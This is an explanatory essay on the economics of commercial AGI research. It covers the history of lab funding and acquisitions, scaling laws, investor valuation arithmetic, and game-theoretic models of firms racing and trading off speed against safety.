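# Why commercial AGI research attracts money, researchers and prestige

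## How AGI research became a commercial business

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it for profit. They attract very large investments and many of the best-paid scientists in the world, and researchers and investors hold them in high regard. Fifteen years ago, AGI was a marginal aim even within computer science, and the few people who pursued it struggled to raise money.

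### The basic terms

There is no agreed test for AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues call the term "frustratingly nebulous" and propose comparing AI with a well-educated adult. Their score covers ten mental abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, each worth 10%, and they warn that it does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects such definitions, arguing that human thinking is not itself general, and favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

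OpenAI's wording is the most useful of these to an investor. A system that outperforms people at most paid work could in principle earn some of what employers now spend on wages, whereas a score on a memory test has no obvious price. For some years, the term also mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), Microsoft, long OpenAI's main backer, stood to lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. The companies dropped that clause in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft now has a non-exclusive license through 2032, however far the technology advances.

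Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, while safety research aims to make them behave as their developers and users intend. Companies organize their work around this distinction. OpenAI (2019), for example, listed capabilities, safety and policy as the three main areas of its staff of about 100. In practice, the two kinds of research overlap. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI calls the separation "a false dichotomy", saying that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models.

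Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Vox in 2023 that a shortage of experiments on the most capable AI models was holding safety research back. If he is right, people who care mainly about safety have reason to raise billions to train such models, just as people who care mainly about profit do. Vox's reporter wrote that one could find this argument "more than a little self-serving."

Labs buy compute, which means the computing power that trains and runs AI models and the chips and data centers that supply it. They pay researchers partly in equity, which is part ownership of a company through shares or options. Equity is often the largest part of an AI researcher's pay, but it is worth a great deal only if the company does well.

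### Why compute became worth buying

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how bad those predictions are. A scaling law is an empirical pattern in how the loss falls as compute, data and model size grow.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, produced the best-known example, most of them while working at OpenAI. They trained many models, the smallest with 768 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the largest with 1.5 billion, on datasets of very different sizes. Then they measured the loss on text that the models had not seen. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the results followed a power law:

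L(C) = (K / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and K is a constant that depends on the text and how the model splits it into pieces. The exponent is small, so returns diminish steeply. Doubling the compute reduces the loss by a little over 3%. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

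Scaling appealed to companies because they could predict its results. A company could train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a far more expensive model before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, mattered very little compared with its overall scale. Research funders usually can't predict progress this way, since nobody can say when the next good idea will come. With scaling, they could pay for a predictable improvement without waiting for a new idea.

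The prediction has limits. Some of the uncertainty in human language is irreducible, so the loss cannot fall to zero, and Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own equations would start to contradict each other at a large enough scale. Later researchers added a constant to get a better fit, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts. The textbook form in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is

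L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where L∞ is the floor, A and α are positive constants, and more compute shrinks only the part of the loss above the floor.

A more serious problem for investors was that Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on the language tasks people care about, and their equation did not predict customer demand. Investors also had to believe that better prediction would produce abilities someone would pay for.

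### From dead end to auction

Companies had begun paying for AI talent well before anyone wrote down that equation. What changed their minds was a result in image recognition.

By the 2000s, most researchers regarded neural networks, mathematical systems loosely modeled on the brain's neurons, as a dead end. Metz (2021) reports in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* that those who persisted often kept the words "neural network" out of their papers to avoid putting off other scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, spent years asking for a second post in the field without success. Winning support for AGI was even harder. DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and two co-founders started in London in 2010 with AGI as its goal, found some wealthy backers, including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. But in Mint's *Why Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google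 in 2014*, Hassabis recalls funding rounds of "barely $10 million."

In the fall of 2012 Hinton and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, published a neural network trained on 1.2 million images to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 17% of the test images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of the original paper) describes this as considerably better than the previous best. The result clearly showed that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, worked.

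Within days the Chinese technology company Baidu got in touch and soon offered $12 million for a few years of the three men's work. Hinton guessed that large companies would pay far more for a business than for new employees, so the three formed DNNresearch, which had no products and no plans to make any. That December, from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, Hinton auctioned the company by email to Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. Each new bid had to raise the price by at least $1 million within the hour. DeepMind, which could offer only its own shares, soon dropped out, and Microsoft followed. When the price reached $44 million, or nearly $15 million per person, Hinton stopped the bidding and chose Google. The University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* made the sale public in March 2013.

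In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, the economists Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) treat the sale as a turning point and an early sign that AI research was moving from universities to firms with large amounts of compute. The sale also suggests that researchers don't simply follow the highest offer. Hinton designed the auction to push the price up, but ended it while Baidu was still bidding because, by Metz's account, he cared more about finding the right home for the research.

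Hassabis made a similar choice a year later, selling DeepMind to Google in January 2014. The price was $650 million according to Mint, though MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) put the reported price at just over $400 million. DeepMind had no revenue, and Hassabis, who was tired of fundraising, had calculated that keeping up with the technology giants would take about $7 billion. Báo Phú Thọ's *Hành trình thâu tóm “startup AI đi trước thời đại” DeepMind*, which draws on a biography by Sebastian Mallaby, describes a walk in 2013 on which Google's co-founder Larry Page asked Hassabis why he did not simply use what Google had already built. Facebook had proposed terms that would have made DeepMind's founders richer. These are recollections from more than a decade later, and people tend to remember their own motives favorably, but DeepMind's small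 funding rounds and the sale itself fit this account.

Technology giants spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, roughly four times as much as in 2010, according to data from the firm Quid in The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016).

### OpenAI changes its form

OpenAI began as a reaction against this concentration. Its founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit whose research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It would encourage its researchers to publish. Donors including Musk and Thiel committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of that in the next few years.

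OpenAI had badly underestimated the cost of its research. In March 2019 it announced that it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and had decided to grow much faster than planned. It said it had seen firsthand that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power. Donors rarely give that much money, so OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, that could sell stakes to investors and give employees "startup-like equity."

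The new company was a hybrid, a business controlled by the nonprofit's board. Board members with a financial stake in it could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, at 100 times the original investment for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. Few venture investments return nearly that much, so the cap cost investors little unless OpenAI was extraordinarily successful.

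OpenAI LP was meant to bring in backers who hoped to make money (Fortune, 2019), and it quickly did so when Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, noted that this was far from the founding idea. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, observed that people in the field who accepted the change mostly gave AGI a serious chance of arriving soon, "something like 'at least 5%'", and saw the profit motive as a necessary evil. Others feared that OpenAI was turning into something it should not be.

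OpenAI changed its corporate structure ten months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling law, so the law cannot have been its original reason for seeking investors. The company had already bet on scale, and the law quantified the expected gains.

Kaplan and his co-author Dario Amodei were among the seven former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021. They wanted a company that put safety first, and they too made it a for-profit, with legal provisions meant to protect the mission from shareholders. By July 2023 Anthropic had raised $1.45 billion, and Vox reported that in a leaked pitch the company had promised investors models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy."

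By then the labs had a mass market, so investors could see that customers existed. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. 虎嗅网's *人工智能八十年进化史* (2026), a Chinese history of AI, credits ChatGPT's plain-language interface with letting people with no training use techniques developed over decades.

Even the generous terms of 2019 became a hindrance. In December 2024, shortly after raising $6.6 billion, OpenAI acknowledged that its structure put it at a disadvantage, and Fortune (2024) noted that the cap on profits may have kept some investors away. OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control, dropped that part of the plan, and underwent a for-profit restructuring in October 2025. Exame puts Microsoft's stake at about 27%. OpenAI's spending still exceeded its sales, and Altman (2026) concedes in *Our principles* that it looks weird to be "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue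 is relatively small." By November 2026, when Anthropic listed its shares, the public could invest directly in a frontier lab.

### Four claims

This history suggests an explanation of why commercial AGI research attracts money, researchers and prestige. It consists of four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

Investors fund AGI research because they expect a profit. OpenAI assumed this when it set its investment terms in 2019, and Microsoft invested within months. Investors can also have other motives, such as keeping a rival from getting ahead, and the first investors in OpenAI LP included a charitable foundation.

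Researchers join AGI companies for pay and resources. These motives are hard to separate because the companies that pay the most also tend to own the most compute. Hinton and Hassabis both seem to have put resources ahead of getting the most money possible, but they were famous or soon to be, and a newly graduated researcher may weigh pay and resources differently.

Prestige here means the esteem of a particular group, such as fellow researchers, investors or the public, and these groups may disagree. It follows money and talent, and then attracts more of both. But cause and effect are hard to separate. Hinton's result, for example, impressed other scientists before any company made an offer.

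The last of the four claims is that wider use of AI across the economy increases investment in it. Supposedly, more capable AI earns more, and those earnings, or the hope of them, lead investors to fund still more capable AI. The early history supports this claim the least. DNNresearch and DeepMind had no customers when they sold for large sums, and OpenAI was deliberately not working on commercial products when Microsoft first invested $1 billion in it. The hope of earnings was enough to start the spending, but economic models and adoption data are needed to judge whether actual use has since increased it.

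## Economic models of why investors fund AGI research

Investors in a company with no commercial products, such as OpenAI in 2019, have to guess what it might earn. They can make the guess more systematic by estimating the value of a successful AGI company and multiplying it by the chance of success. Economists have also modeled what happens when several companies compete for the same prize, and what changes when outsiders bear much of the risk. These models contain little data and are useful mainly for showing which assumptions would make heavy spending sensible.

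### The investor's calculation

Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) gave this figure in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* when they launched a company to help automate all work, and called the potential market "absurdly large."

The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI could do 20% of the world's paid work, and one developer's revenue equals 5% of the wages for that work. The developer keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, and investors value it at 15 times its yearly profit. It has a 5% chance of reaching that valuation and is otherwise worth nothing.

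| Step | Developer captures 5% | Developer captures 2% |
|---|---|---|
| World wages | $60 trillion | $60 trillion |
| Wages for work AI could do (20%) | $12 trillion | $12 trillion |
| Developer's yearly revenue | $600 billion | $240 billion |
| Yearly profit (30%) | $180 billion | $72 billion |
| Value if it succeeds (15 times profit) | $2.7 trillion | $1.08 trillion |
| Value now (5% chance of success) | $135 billion | $54 billion |

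At $135 billion, buying the whole company is a fair bet even though it fails 19 times out of 20, because shareholders can lose only what they paid, while success multiplies their money by 20. If success took ten years and investors wanted a return of 10% a year, the company would be worth only about $52 billion today.

Because the assumptions are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the estimated value. But some are much less certain than others. Investors know roughly what margins and valuations large technology companies achieve, but the share of value a developer can keep could be almost anything, because it depends on how many rivals can sell the same work. A company with the only AI accountant could charge slightly less than a human accountant. If five companies sold equally good ones, the price would fall toward the cost of running them, and customers would keep most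 of the savings.

The chance of success and the share captured are also connected. If AGI is easy to build, this developer is more likely to succeed, but so are its rivals, which would reduce its share. An investor who estimates the two separately will therefore tend to pay too much.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares in 2026, it encouraged investors to size its market by the value of the world's knowledge work, which it put at more than $40 trillion a year. Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity* points out that an addressable market is not a sales forecast, and that no company expects to capture all of it. In Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026), Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC accepts this way of sizing the market but adds that cheaper open-source systems could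 easily reduce Anthropic's share.

### Rivalry as a contest

The example treats the chance of success as fixed. In practice, a company can improve its chances by spending more, and so can its rivals.

Suppose that n equal firms compete for a prize worth V, and that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. If one firm spends x and the others together spend Y, its expected profit is

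V·x/(x + Y) − x

One more dollar of spending raises the firm's expected winnings by V·Y/(x + Y)². The firm keeps spending until that gain is down to one dollar. Since the firms are equal, they all choose the same x, so Y is (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. Substituting these into the condition gives V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, and therefore

x = (n − 1)V/n²

Together the n firms spend n times as much, or (n − 1)V/n.

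If the prize is worth $100 billion, two competing firms would spend $25 billion each, or $50 billion in total, and each could expect a profit of $25 billion. Five firms would spend $16 billion each, or $80 billion in total, and each could expect a profit of only $4 billion. As more firms compete, each spends less but their total spending rises, until it nearly equals the value of the prize.

The firms would all be better off spending less. If all five cut their spending to $1.6 billion, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and together they would save $72 billion. But any one of them could then raise its spending to about $19 billion and have a 75% chance of winning. Investors who own shares in all five firms would prefer that they all spend less, since these investors collect the prize whoever wins. Much of the money in AI may come from investors like these. Axios' *Anthropic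 IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicts that most institutional investors will spread their holdings across the large AI companies.

If each losing firm earns L, every firm is sure of at least L and competes only for the difference, V − L. Each firm then spends (n − 1)(V − L)/n². With five firms and $20 billion for each loser, spending falls from $16 billion to $12.8 billion per firm, and expected profit rises from $4 billion to $23.2 billion. Firms may therefore spend less competing for a large market with room for several successful companies than for a smaller one that a single winner takes.

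Losing can also leave a company worse off than before the race. A search company, for instance, could lose its existing business to a rival's AI. Suppose each of the four losing firms also loses $20 billion of existing business. The gap between winning and losing is now $120 billion, each firm spends $19.2 billion, and each can expect to lose $15.2 billion. Competing is still better than dropping out, because a firm that drops out is certain to lose $20 billion. Heavy spending by an established technology company is therefore weak evidence that it expects a profit from AI.

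The contest model can explain why companies hurry and duplicate each other's work, but it assumes that there is a prize to win. In the model, a firm with no rivals would spend nothing, because it would win the prize anyway. That is a large gap, since in reality research spending helps determine whether anyone builds AGI at all.

### Research races

Economists were studying races of this kind decades before frontier labs existed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the literature to Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980). In those early models, each firm chose its research spending once, and the question was how the number of rivals affected the speed of research. In the following years, economists including Fudenberg, Harris and Vickers built models in which firms could watch each other's progress and respond. A firm that falls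 behind in these models may overtake the leader or give up. If firms that fall behind give up, an early lead is worth more to investors, because it discourages competition as well as improving the leader's odds of winning.

People who fall behind don't necessarily give up, though. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A company with shareholders and lawyers may behave differently from people playing an idealized game.

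The best-known model of a race to build AI, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about such risk-taking. In it, n teams each have a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets 0.

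If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the solution is short. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s·e more than losing. But if it wins anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, success is less likely by ε. The team stops cutting corners when the gain, s·e/µ, equals the cost, 1/n. This gives

s = µ/(e·n)

as long as the answer is below 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams produce 80%. These are the same fractions of the prize that two and five firms spend in the Tullock contest. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

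The race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities. It rises to 67% whether each team knows only its own capability or both teams know both. Teams without this knowledge all take the same moderate risk, but a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners on safety.

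Enmity can represent money as well as hostility. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model for firms, and the losers' payoff of 1 − e corresponds to L in the spending contest. However, Armstrong and colleagues do not explain where the teams' money comes from. Their teams have fixed resources and choose only how careful to be.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources toward speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

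This could also explain why people who run AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the technology. A firm that would lose by slowing down alone can gain from a rule that slows everyone. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. These executives may also be sincerely worried.

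Rivalry does not always lead to a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader pauses to let safety knowledge catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects its rival to do. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can temporarily hide its progress, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. The firms in the model ignore harm to other people, so they hold back only out of self-interest.

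### When outsiders bear the risk

A company decides whether to release a product by weighing its own profits and losses, even though its customers may gain far more than it earns and bystanders may lose far more than it would have to pay.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when these two errors cancel. Consider a single firm with no competitors. Its incentive to release an AI system matches society's if

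external harm / liability = consumer surplus / profit

External harm is the part of the damage the firm does not pay for, liability is the part it does pay for, and consumer surplus is what customers gain beyond the price they pay.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a safe system brings the firm a profit of $10 billion and its customers a surplus of $30 billion, while an unsafe one does $400 billion of damage. If the firm must pay for $100 billion of the damage, both ratios equal 3 (30/10 and 300/100). The firm then gains on average from a release if the chance that the system is unsafe is below 10/(10 + 100), or 9.1%. Society's threshold is the same, at 40/(40 + 400). If the firm has to pay only $40 billion, it will accept a risk of up to 20%. If it has to pay for all the damage, it will refuse any risk above 2.4% and hold back some systems that would, on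 average, do more good than harm.

Liability is limited in practice because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and insurance might not cover the rest. Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The example with the low payment is therefore more realistic for the largest risks. Tan (2025) reaches a related conclusion in *The Suicide Region*, which treats the race as a choice between investing now and waiting. In that model, the race stops only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin.

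Competition can distort firms' decisions about when to release their systems, even when liability is set correctly. Choi and colleagues add a second firm and give an advantage to whichever enters the market first. Both firms may then release early, although they would earn more if both waited. Sometimes a firm releases early only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out. When testing reveals little and the two systems are very similar, each firm may instead wait for the other to try its system on the public, which leads to too little early release even from the firms' own point of view.

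Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effects of rivalry and shared risk. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their compute to spend on capabilities research. Faster research brings forward the payoff and improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. The reduction in danger that a racing lab requires before it accepts another month of delay is 33 times as large as it would be if the labs acted together.

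Most of the difference comes from competition for the prize. Of the required 8.3-point reduction in cumulative hazard, Gan's measure of total danger, this competition accounts for 7.5 points. Another 0.5 comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.25 comes from impatience. In Gan's scenario, the labs race through the final stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule extends that stage to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%.

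These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not measure the real industry. Gan took the 75% from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would spend half their compute on research. The split also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk if it is done first, but only 39% if each lab already counts all the danger from its own research. Counting harm to everyone else would widen the gap further, because even labs acting together protect only their own future profits.

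Avoiding the harm to everyone else could be worth a great deal of money. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from what people pay to reduce ordinary risks to their lives. By that standard, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI would be worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations is ignored. No single company could collect that sum from the people it protected.

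### Why capabilities pay better than safety

A lab that makes its model better at programming can charge programmers for the improvement. But if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe, everyone benefits, including its rivals and people who have never bought anything from it, and it cannot charge them for that benefit. A profit-seeking investor therefore has a much stronger reason to fund capabilities research than safety research.

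Anthropic's statements to investors support part of this argument. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company described the returns on its safety spending as unclear but said new models drive usage and therefore revenue. Models less than six months old generated more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company also acknowledged that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors. In an ordinary week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not automate its own research.

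But safety can also help sell AI products. A bank will not let an AI agent move money if it cannot trust the agent to follow instructions. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) recounts Amodei's argument that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. Anthropic also told investors that it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems. A company selling shares has an incentive to say this, so its admission that the returns are unclear is more informative. Still, some safety work has plainly made products better. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which made chatbots much more useful.

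Safety can even be a condition of making any sales. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two firms that share a market in proportion to their speed. A firm that ignores safety moves faster, but customers may find out and stop buying from it. Suppose ignoring safety doubles a firm's speed, so it takes two-thirds of the market instead of half. If the chance of exposure is q, its expected share is (1 − q) × 2/3, which exceeds one half only when q is below 25%. This simple version leaves out the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first, both of which make ignoring safety more tempting.

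The market gives labs a stronger reason to pay for reliability and security than to study rare disasters. Customers notice when an agent deletes files or leaks data, and can switch to another provider, but they can't observe a small chance of a catastrophe. Most of the victims of a catastrophe would also not be customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) adds that fear of costly regulation can create a profit motive for safety, though fierce competition may distort it.

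A lab also has some selfish interest in preventing disasters, including those its rivals might cause. In Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. This shared risk also weakens the motive, because a lab that pays for precautions protects its competitors' business as well as its own.

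### How competition erodes the prize

The strongest economic reason for investors to hold back is that they might pay for AGI and see the profits go to someone else. High profits attract imitators and new suppliers, who push prices down.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe this process for compute. They treat work as many small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine needs to perform them. As technology improves, machines can take on more demanding tasks. While compute is scarce, a chip that does the work of a well-paid person can earn a very high return, which encourages companies to build more chips and data centers. Once there are enough, compute becomes "just another form of capital" and earns the same return as any other investment. Korinek and Suh note that this adjustment may take a long time, so early investors could still do very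 well.

Their model also exposes a problem with the $60 trillion in the investor's calculation, which is based on today's wages. In Korinek and Suh's two AGI scenarios, in which machines can do every task within 5 or 20 years, output grows about ten times faster than usual, but wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation. If machines made the work in the example 90% cheaper and the world bought no more of it, the developer's revenue would also fall by 90%, and the stake would be worth $13.5 billion instead of $135 billion. The economy could gain enormously from AGI even if its developers earned far less than the wages they replaced.

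The price of processing text with AI has already fallen 97% from its level at the end of 2024, according to Morningstar figures cited by Yeni Şafak. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only about four months. The cost of running models has also fallen, so lower prices do not prove that profits are disappearing. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a further 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its current pace.

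Critics writing in Lawfare object to the idea of a race for a prize. They argue that there is no finish line and that a leader's progress often speeds up its competitors, because rivals quickly copy or reverse-engineer new knowledge. They add that AI products have few of the network effects that protect a social network, which becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Choi and colleagues, however, give reasons to think that a lead can last. Users' questions and corrections supply data for improving a model, an AI agent that has learned a customer's habits is hard to replace, and a lab with better AI can use it to develop the next model faster.

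So far, no company has kept the top position among paid models for long. But more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so even a four-month lead can be worth a lot of money. Investors may be paying for a long series of smaller contests rather than one prize of $2.7 trillion. In each contest, a new model has to earn back its cost before a cheaper equivalent appears.

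## Models of how wider use feeds investment

A developer whose lead lasts only a few months earns more in that time if more industries are ready to buy. Wider use can therefore strengthen the reinvestment loop, in which actual or hoped-for earnings from AI fund better AI.

Economists modeled a similar cycle in the 1990s for technologies such as electricity and computers. Recent models also include AI's ability to help with the research that improves it.

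### General-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use and that improves as they adopt it. In *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg divide the economy into a sector that develops the core technology and many that apply it. The applying sectors also have to do some inventing. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their machines.

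Improvements in the core technology give sectors more reason to reorganize around it. As more sectors do, the market for the next improvement grows, so the developer has more reason to make it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a better chip would cost $9 billion to develop. Each sector that uses chips would gain $4 billion from it, and the developer could charge for half of that gain. With four sectors, the developer would earn only $8 billion, so it would not develop the chip, even though the chip would be worth $16 billion to the economy. If a fifth sector started using chips, the developer would earn $10 billion and go ahead. Each of the other four sectors would then gain $2 billion, after paying the developer, without having done anything.

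Suppose that adopting chips costs the fifth sector $3 billion, and that today's chips would bring it only $2 billion in benefits. It will adopt only if it expects the better chip, which would bring it another $2 billion after paying for it. But the developer will make the better chip only if it expects the fifth sector to adopt. Each therefore does what it expects the other to do. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that markets tend to invest too little in general-purpose technologies, and too late.

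The theory gives investors a reason to spend before customers appear, since the spending can help attract those customers. It also implies that investors may have to wait a long time for returns. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, a follow-up by Helpman and Trajtenberg, models an economy that has to build complementary inputs before a new technology pays off. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall at first, and strong growth comes only once enough of those inputs exist. Until then, funding has to come from somewhere other than the technology's own earnings. Poor early results are also hard to interpret, because a technology that will eventually transform the economy can look for years like one that never will.

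### From investment to automation and back

The theory of general-purpose technologies shows why the loop might exist, but not how strong it is. *GATE*, which the research institute Epoch AI published in March 2025, is a model of the world economy that quantifies each step of the loop.

The model starts with spending on compute. At the time, Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $30,000 and could perform about 3 × 10^22 operations a year, so a dollar bought roughly 10^18 operations a year. Large data centers cost more per operation because they also need cooling, power and networks. Money also pays for research on chips and algorithms. Better chip designs improve only the chips bought afterward, but better algorithms also make every existing chip more useful. Epoch therefore tracks "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms. The stock of chips loses about 30% of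 its value each year through wear and obsolescence, so the economy has to keep buying chips to maintain it.

Effective compute then determines how much work AI can do. Epoch assumes that AI automates the same additional share of tasks each time effective compute grows tenfold:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · log₁₀(C/C₀)/g

Here f is the share of tasks that AI can do, f₀ is the share it can do at the start, C is effective compute, C₀ is the level at which automation begins to spread, and g is the number of tenfold increases between C₀ and full automation. If f₀ is 10% and g is 6, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 15% of tasks. Because better chips and algorithms also raise effective compute, a tenfold increase need not cost ten times as much money.

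Epoch's model divides compute between training, which extends the range of tasks that AI can do, and running the trained AI to do them. Epoch measures the compute used for running AI in "digital workers", dividing the compute assigned to a task by the compute needed to match one person's output. A company can copy a trained AI for almost nothing, but it needs chips to run each copy.

Automation raises output, but the tasks that people still do limit how much. A construction company with unlimited free architectural drawings still needs bricklayers. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gives −0.65 as the model's default value for the parameter that sets the strength of this bottleneck. At that value, if AI supplied unlimited labor for a share f of all tasks, the economy's effective labor would be multiplied by (1 − f)^(−1/0.65). If the displaced workers all moved to the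 remaining tasks, it would be multiplied by a further 1/(1 − f).

| Share of tasks automated | Multiple if displaced workers don't move | Multiple if they all move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 35 | 345 |

Unlimited AI labor in half of all tasks would less than triple effective labor unless workers could change jobs. The last tasks to be automated matter most, so an investor who expects AI to stall at 50% of tasks should value it very differently from one who expects it to reach 90%.

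Finally, the economy divides its output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research, and other capital such as factories. Larger output leaves more to invest in AI. This investment buys more compute, which starts the cycle again.

### Adjustment costs, uncertainty and the single planner

Money cannot buy unlimited chips at today's price. New chip factories take roughly 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, and they depend on specialized equipment that is itself hard to produce quickly. In *GATE*, the average price of new compute, as a multiple of its normal price, is

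((1 + a·u)^χ − 1)/(χ·a·u)

where u is the amount of new compute as a proportion of the existing stock, and a and χ determine how steeply costs rise. Epoch considers values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, adding 10% to the stock in a year costs 1.1 times the normal price per unit. Adding 100% costs 2.3 times the normal price, and adding 200% costs 4.3 times. A sudden wave of investment therefore produces less extra compute than the dollar figures suggest, which slows the loop.

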